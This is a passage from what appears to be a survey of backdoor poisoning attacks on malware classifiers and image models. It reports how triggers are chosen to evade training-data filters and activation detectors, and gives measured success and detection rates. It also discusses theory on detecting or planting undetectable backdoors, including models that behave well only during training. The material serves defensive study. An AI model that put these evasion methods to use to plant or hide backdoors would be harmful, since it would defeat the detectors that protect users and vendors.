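| AndroZoo | 8 | 31 → 27 | 63 → 78 | 61 → 71 |
| AndroZoo | 128 | 25 → 32 | 59 → 91 | 57 → 92 |

The score rose in eight of the twelve cases and fell in four. On BODMAS, it fell in every case where the autoencoder could use 128 numbers, which fits the explanation about room. So a defender can't rely on the attacker's poison backfiring. Triggered malware far from the benign class may also escape CADE if it's close to the malicious class.

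An attacker can also change the malware itself too much. Without any poisoning, larger changes eventually made attacks on the classifier paired with CADE less successful, because they produced feature values unlike any in the training data. This effect was strongest for changes planned on a surrogate classifier, because the planning did not keep the malware close to the benign centre.

Transcendent ranked files by their distance from the boundary between the classes, so pushing malware deep into the benign side helped the attacker. On BODMAS, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own last layer than when it used a separate autoencoder. That comparison involved no poisoning, but it supports the view that a detector is easier to fool when it relies on signals from the model under attack.

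These attackers were only partly adaptive. They planned each change on a surrogate classifier or a surrogate autoencoder, never both, and they didn't know the vendor's models or most of the training data. An attacker who targeted both models at once would probably do better. On the other hand, the researchers changed feature vectors rather than real programs, and the attacker supplied every file added in retraining, which wouldn't happen in a vendor's update.

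### Triggers that blend in

In 2020, the triggers that training-data filters couldn't find were also the weak ones. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026) shows that this trade-off between evasion and strength now favours the defender much less.

The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data for LightGBM classifiers, using samples of EMBER and its 2024 successor. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only the values. The success rate is calculated only on malware that the clean model catches with the trigger in place, so it measures false negatives caused by the poisoning. The table averages three runs in which the attacker poisoned benign programs that resembled malware. "Poison found" is the share of inserted files that an isolation forest identified.

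| Trigger values | Success, EMBER 2018 | Poison found | Success, EMBER 2024 | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Combinations common in benign files, 2020 method | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Combinations common in benign files, new method | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values from typical benign files | 42.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

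The strongest trigger was always easy to find, but attackers could hide most of the poison by accepting a success rate a few points lower. Two other filters gave broadly similar results. One of them, which looks for the direction in which the data varies most, found 59% to 98% of the poison for the most conspicuous triggers and 1% to 10% for the high values and the new combinations.

The researchers consider the high values and their new way of choosing combinations the best compromises. On EMBER 2018, though, the 2020 method beat the new one on both measures. The new method's success rate there had a standard deviation of 19 points, so three runs are too few to tell which is better.

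Much of the attack's success depended on which files the attacker poisoned. When the attacker picked benign programs at random, attacks using rare values succeeded 78% of the time on EMBER 2018 but only 16% on the 2024 data. Attacks using the 2020 combinations succeeded 47% and 7% of the time, respectively.

This study tested only filters that clean training data, not test-time detectors. A trigger built from ordinary values would also make the malware harder for a distance-based test-time detector to catch. But the malware still contains its harmful features, which the poisoned benign programs lack, so a test-time detector could catch much of the malware even if a training-data filter finds none of the poison. The study also worked only with feature vectors and never built the triggers into working programs.

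In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) used a pattern in MalConv's internal features as the trigger, rather than a fixed trigger in the file. Different byte sequences can produce this pattern, so two triggered files may have no added bytes in common. All the inserted files were benign and correctly labelled. The table gives the best result for each level of knowledge.

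| What the attacker knew about MalConv | Training data poisoned | Triggered malware passed |
|---|---|---|
| Its design and trained weights | 0.1% | 100% |
| Its design and a fifth of its original training data | 3% | 38% |
| Its design only | 9% | 32% |

An attacker with full knowledge got all 4,000 test files past the classifier. The success rate is much lower in the other rows, which suggests that keeping a model's weights secret helps a vendor a lot, although an attacker may be able to extract them from a product installed on a customer's machine.

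D'Onghia and colleagues then tried STRIP on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean files. They blended two programs by cutting both into chunks and picking one program's chunk at random for each position. Predictions for triggered and clean files differed somewhat, but not enough to tell the two groups apart. The researchers think the blending disabled the trigger. A rough calculation supports this. The fully informed attacker's trigger had 13 internal features. If each depends on a single chunk and the trigger needs all of them, it would survive about one blend in 8,192.

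MNTD, which classifies whole models, did little better than guessing after training on 400 small-scale copies. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest changing MNTD and STRIP to work on internal features instead of bytes, but they tested neither this nor a detector of unusual activations. Their trigger raises certain features above the average for both benign and malicious files, so an activation detector might do better than STRIP if those high values are also rare.

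D'Onghia and colleagues put their triggers at the end of the file or in the padding between sections, where there is no code. In 2021, Lucas and colleagues proposed blanking out every section without code as a defence against evasion, and D'Onghia and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat their attack. A defender could run each passed file through the classifier again with those parts blanked, and quarantine it if the verdict changed. Lucas and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy, but mostly on programs that weren't packed, meaning compressed or encrypted to hide their contents. Packed programs often keep code in unusual places, so blanking could cause errors on them. An attacker who knew about the blanking could try to hide the trigger in the code itself, which D'Onghia and colleagues plan to attempt.

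### Activations that match

The most direct attack on a detector like Wood and Johnstone's would make the protected malware's activations look like those of benign files. Image researchers have shown that this is possible, under conditions that malware attackers don't always have.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers to respond to a trigger while producing activations that a second network couldn't use to tell triggered images from clean ones. They then applied two defences that use activations to filter the training data. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts them into two clusters. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering and retraining.

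| Network and images | Direction filter, ordinary attack | Direction filter, adaptive attack | Clustering, ordinary attack | Clustering, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, photographs | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, photographs | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

The defender had help in the clustering test, because Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster that contained more poison.

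A filter that removes most of the poison can still fail, because a retrained model may learn the trigger from what remains. A test-time detector that caught the same share of triggered files would still be of some use. The direction filter's counts, however, show that its signal had disappeared. The filter discarded about 46% of the photographs in the targeted class, so random removal would have left about 54% of the poison. The filter left 63% for one network and 47% for the other. On traffic signs it did worse than random removal, leaving 69% and 54% of the poison instead of 31%.

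Clustering still worked partially in one case, the VGG network on traffic signs. Its score there fell from 0.997 for the ordinary attack to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means chance. For the same type of network on photographs, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.0006.

Tan and Shokri assume an attacker who controls the training process, such as a supplier of finished models or a dishonest employee. Someone who uploads files to VirusTotal doesn't have that control. The paper's results therefore show how well an activation detector would work on a classifier bought from a malicious supplier, but they are weak evidence about poisoning through data alone.

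In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that a wide range of earlier poisoning attacks on image classifiers leave triggered and clean inputs with separate activations. They then designed attacks that greatly reduce this separation, even though the attacker chooses only the poisoned data and has no control over training. Several defences that rely on the separation performed poorly against these attacks.

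So the separation that activation detectors look for is common but not inevitable. Beatrix, from the same year, compares products of activations and could detect differences that comparing averages would miss. It wouldn't help if the activations matched closely in every respect, and Tan and Shokri's second network pushes them towards that. None of this has a direct counterpart in malware yet. A photograph is still usable after a few pixels change, but an attacker who poisons a malware classifier has to produce working programs and may have no way to give them false labels.

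### A game with one suspicious input

Experiments can only cover attacks that someone has thought of. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise a trigger at run time, whoever the attacker is and even if the attacker knows the defender's method. They define the following game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a clean function f from a set of allowed functions, F. Each function labels every input 0 or 1.
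2. Chance selects one input, x\*, from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must label x\* differently from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and x\*. The defender can read the function's full description and see its labels on random inputs from D, and must decide which pair it is.

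The set F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the attacker does. A "trigger" here is one complete input, not a pattern that the attacker can add to many files. The closest match in malware is a single target protected by triggerless poisoning.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions in F are. The standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible combination. A rule that flags every file above some size has a VC dimension of 1. It can flag or pass any one file, but of two files it can't flag the smaller and pass the larger. If d is the VC dimension of F and computing time is unlimited, the best confidence the defender can reach is

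max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. When ε is too large, the defender can do no better than toss a coin.

In the winning strategy, the defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, fits a new function to those labels, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's label. Most samples are too small to include an input on which f\* is wrong, so most of the new functions don't learn the backdoor. Levine and Feizi's defence also takes a majority vote, but its models learn from the original training files instead of from the suspect classifier's labels.

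The theorem offers little reassurance for real classifiers. A linear classifier with EMBER's 2,351 features has a VC dimension of 2,352. With the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch, a 99% chance of winning would require f\* to disagree with f on no more than about one file in 3.5 million, and each of the new functions would need about 700,000 labelled files. Retraining even an unpoisoned malware classifier changes far more verdicts than that. Neural networks are usually even more flexible. The constants may be generous, and malware files are not the worst possible distribution, but the gap is still large.

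A 99% win rate in the game also isn't enough. Half the game's inputs are triggers, so a defender could reach that rate by flagging every trigger and 2% of ordinary inputs. Triggers are far rarer in practice, so nearly all of that defender's flags would be false alarms.

### Fast defences and hidden mechanisms

The voting strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study fast defenders. They compare defence with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which an algorithm sees random labelled examples and must find a function that is probably almost right. If a fast algorithm can PAC-learn the functions in F, a fast defence also exists, as long as ε is small enough. The reverse isn't true, because they construct functions that are easy to defend but hard to learn.

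If the classifier is a decision tree, a defender can detect a backdoor without learning anything. Suppose the inputs are strings of random yes-or-no values. The tree tests one value at each branch until the input reaches a leaf, and only about one input in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep. A backdoor must affect very few inputs, so the tree has to use a deep leaf to separate inputs with the trigger from all others. The defender checks how deep the input's leaf is, which takes no longer than classifying the input.

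This proof doesn't cover LightGBM, because LightGBM adds up many trees and the features of real files are far from random. A similar check might count how many trusted benign files land in the same leaves as the suspicious file. Christiano and colleagues expect related methods to work for other functions of this general type, but leave that to future research.

A logical formula credited to Thomas Read shows how a backdoor could escape an activation detector. The formula is built from simple two-input gates and gives the wrong answer on only one input, the trigger. Every gate receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks the gates one by one finds nothing unusual when the trigger arrives. A logically equivalent formula has a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. Whether the backdoor leaves a visible trace therefore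 depends on how the function computes its answer as well as on what it computes.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence works for sufficiently complex functions. Their result covers circuits of polynomial size, which include practically any program that runs quickly. Even with the complete function and the trigger itself, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing. The proof rests on cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

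### Where malware departs from the game

The most important assumption is that x\* is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues need it because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily. A malware author does choose which file to protect, and can pick one that already resembles benign software or prepare several and keep the one that the detector misses. The defender in the game can also draw fresh inputs from D that the attacker hasn't influenced, whereas a vendor's newest files may include the attacker's.

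In other respects, the game is harder for the defender than malware detection. Because x\* comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, it doesn't look suspicious on its own. Similarity to known malware and distance from benign files would therefore be useless in the game, but they may help detect real malware.

The attacker in the game can also replace f with any function in F, whereas a poisoner who only contributes files has to accept whatever function the vendor's training produces from them. A defence that beats the game's attacker would therefore beat the poisoner too, if the other assumptions held. But a proof that the game's attacker wins, such as the one about circuits, doesn't show that the poisoner can.

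### Undetectable backdoors

The same limitation applies to the best-known theoretical result on hidden backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone paid to train a model can plant a backdoor that the client has no practical way of finding.

One of their constructions works for any model and is based on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. A client who can only query the backdoored model can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the clean version. The other construction works for certain learning methods that rely on randomly generated features. A client who examines the weights and training data of such a model still can't tell that anything is wrong. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on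 the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

An attacker who uploads files to a public platform controls some of the data but not the algorithm or the random numbers, which is almost the opposite of the trainer's position in these proofs. A vendor can rule out that trainer by training its own classifier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also separates the two cases, as its title indicates. A hospital that buys a finished classifier is closer to the client in the proofs, because it has to trust whoever trained the model.

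The proofs also cover a client who inspects a model without having a triggered input, whereas a test-time detector examines the file that the attacker wants to get through. Christiano and colleagues chose to study detection at run time for this reason.

A defender may not need to detect the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues report that Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to remove the backdoor from a model, provided that the model's output changes smoothly with its input. That condition fits malware poorly, since adding a single permission changes a feature from 0 to 1. In later work by Goldwasser and others, the defender queries the suspect model and computes a corrected label without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Their efficient methods are for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and LightGBM and MalConv are neither.

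Poisoned files might still teach a network a backdoor that is just as hard to recognise. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They were writing about models that learn to behave well only during training. They suggest that access to the training data and the whole training process might be enough to find the trigger anyway, and an antivirus vendor that trains its own classifier has both.
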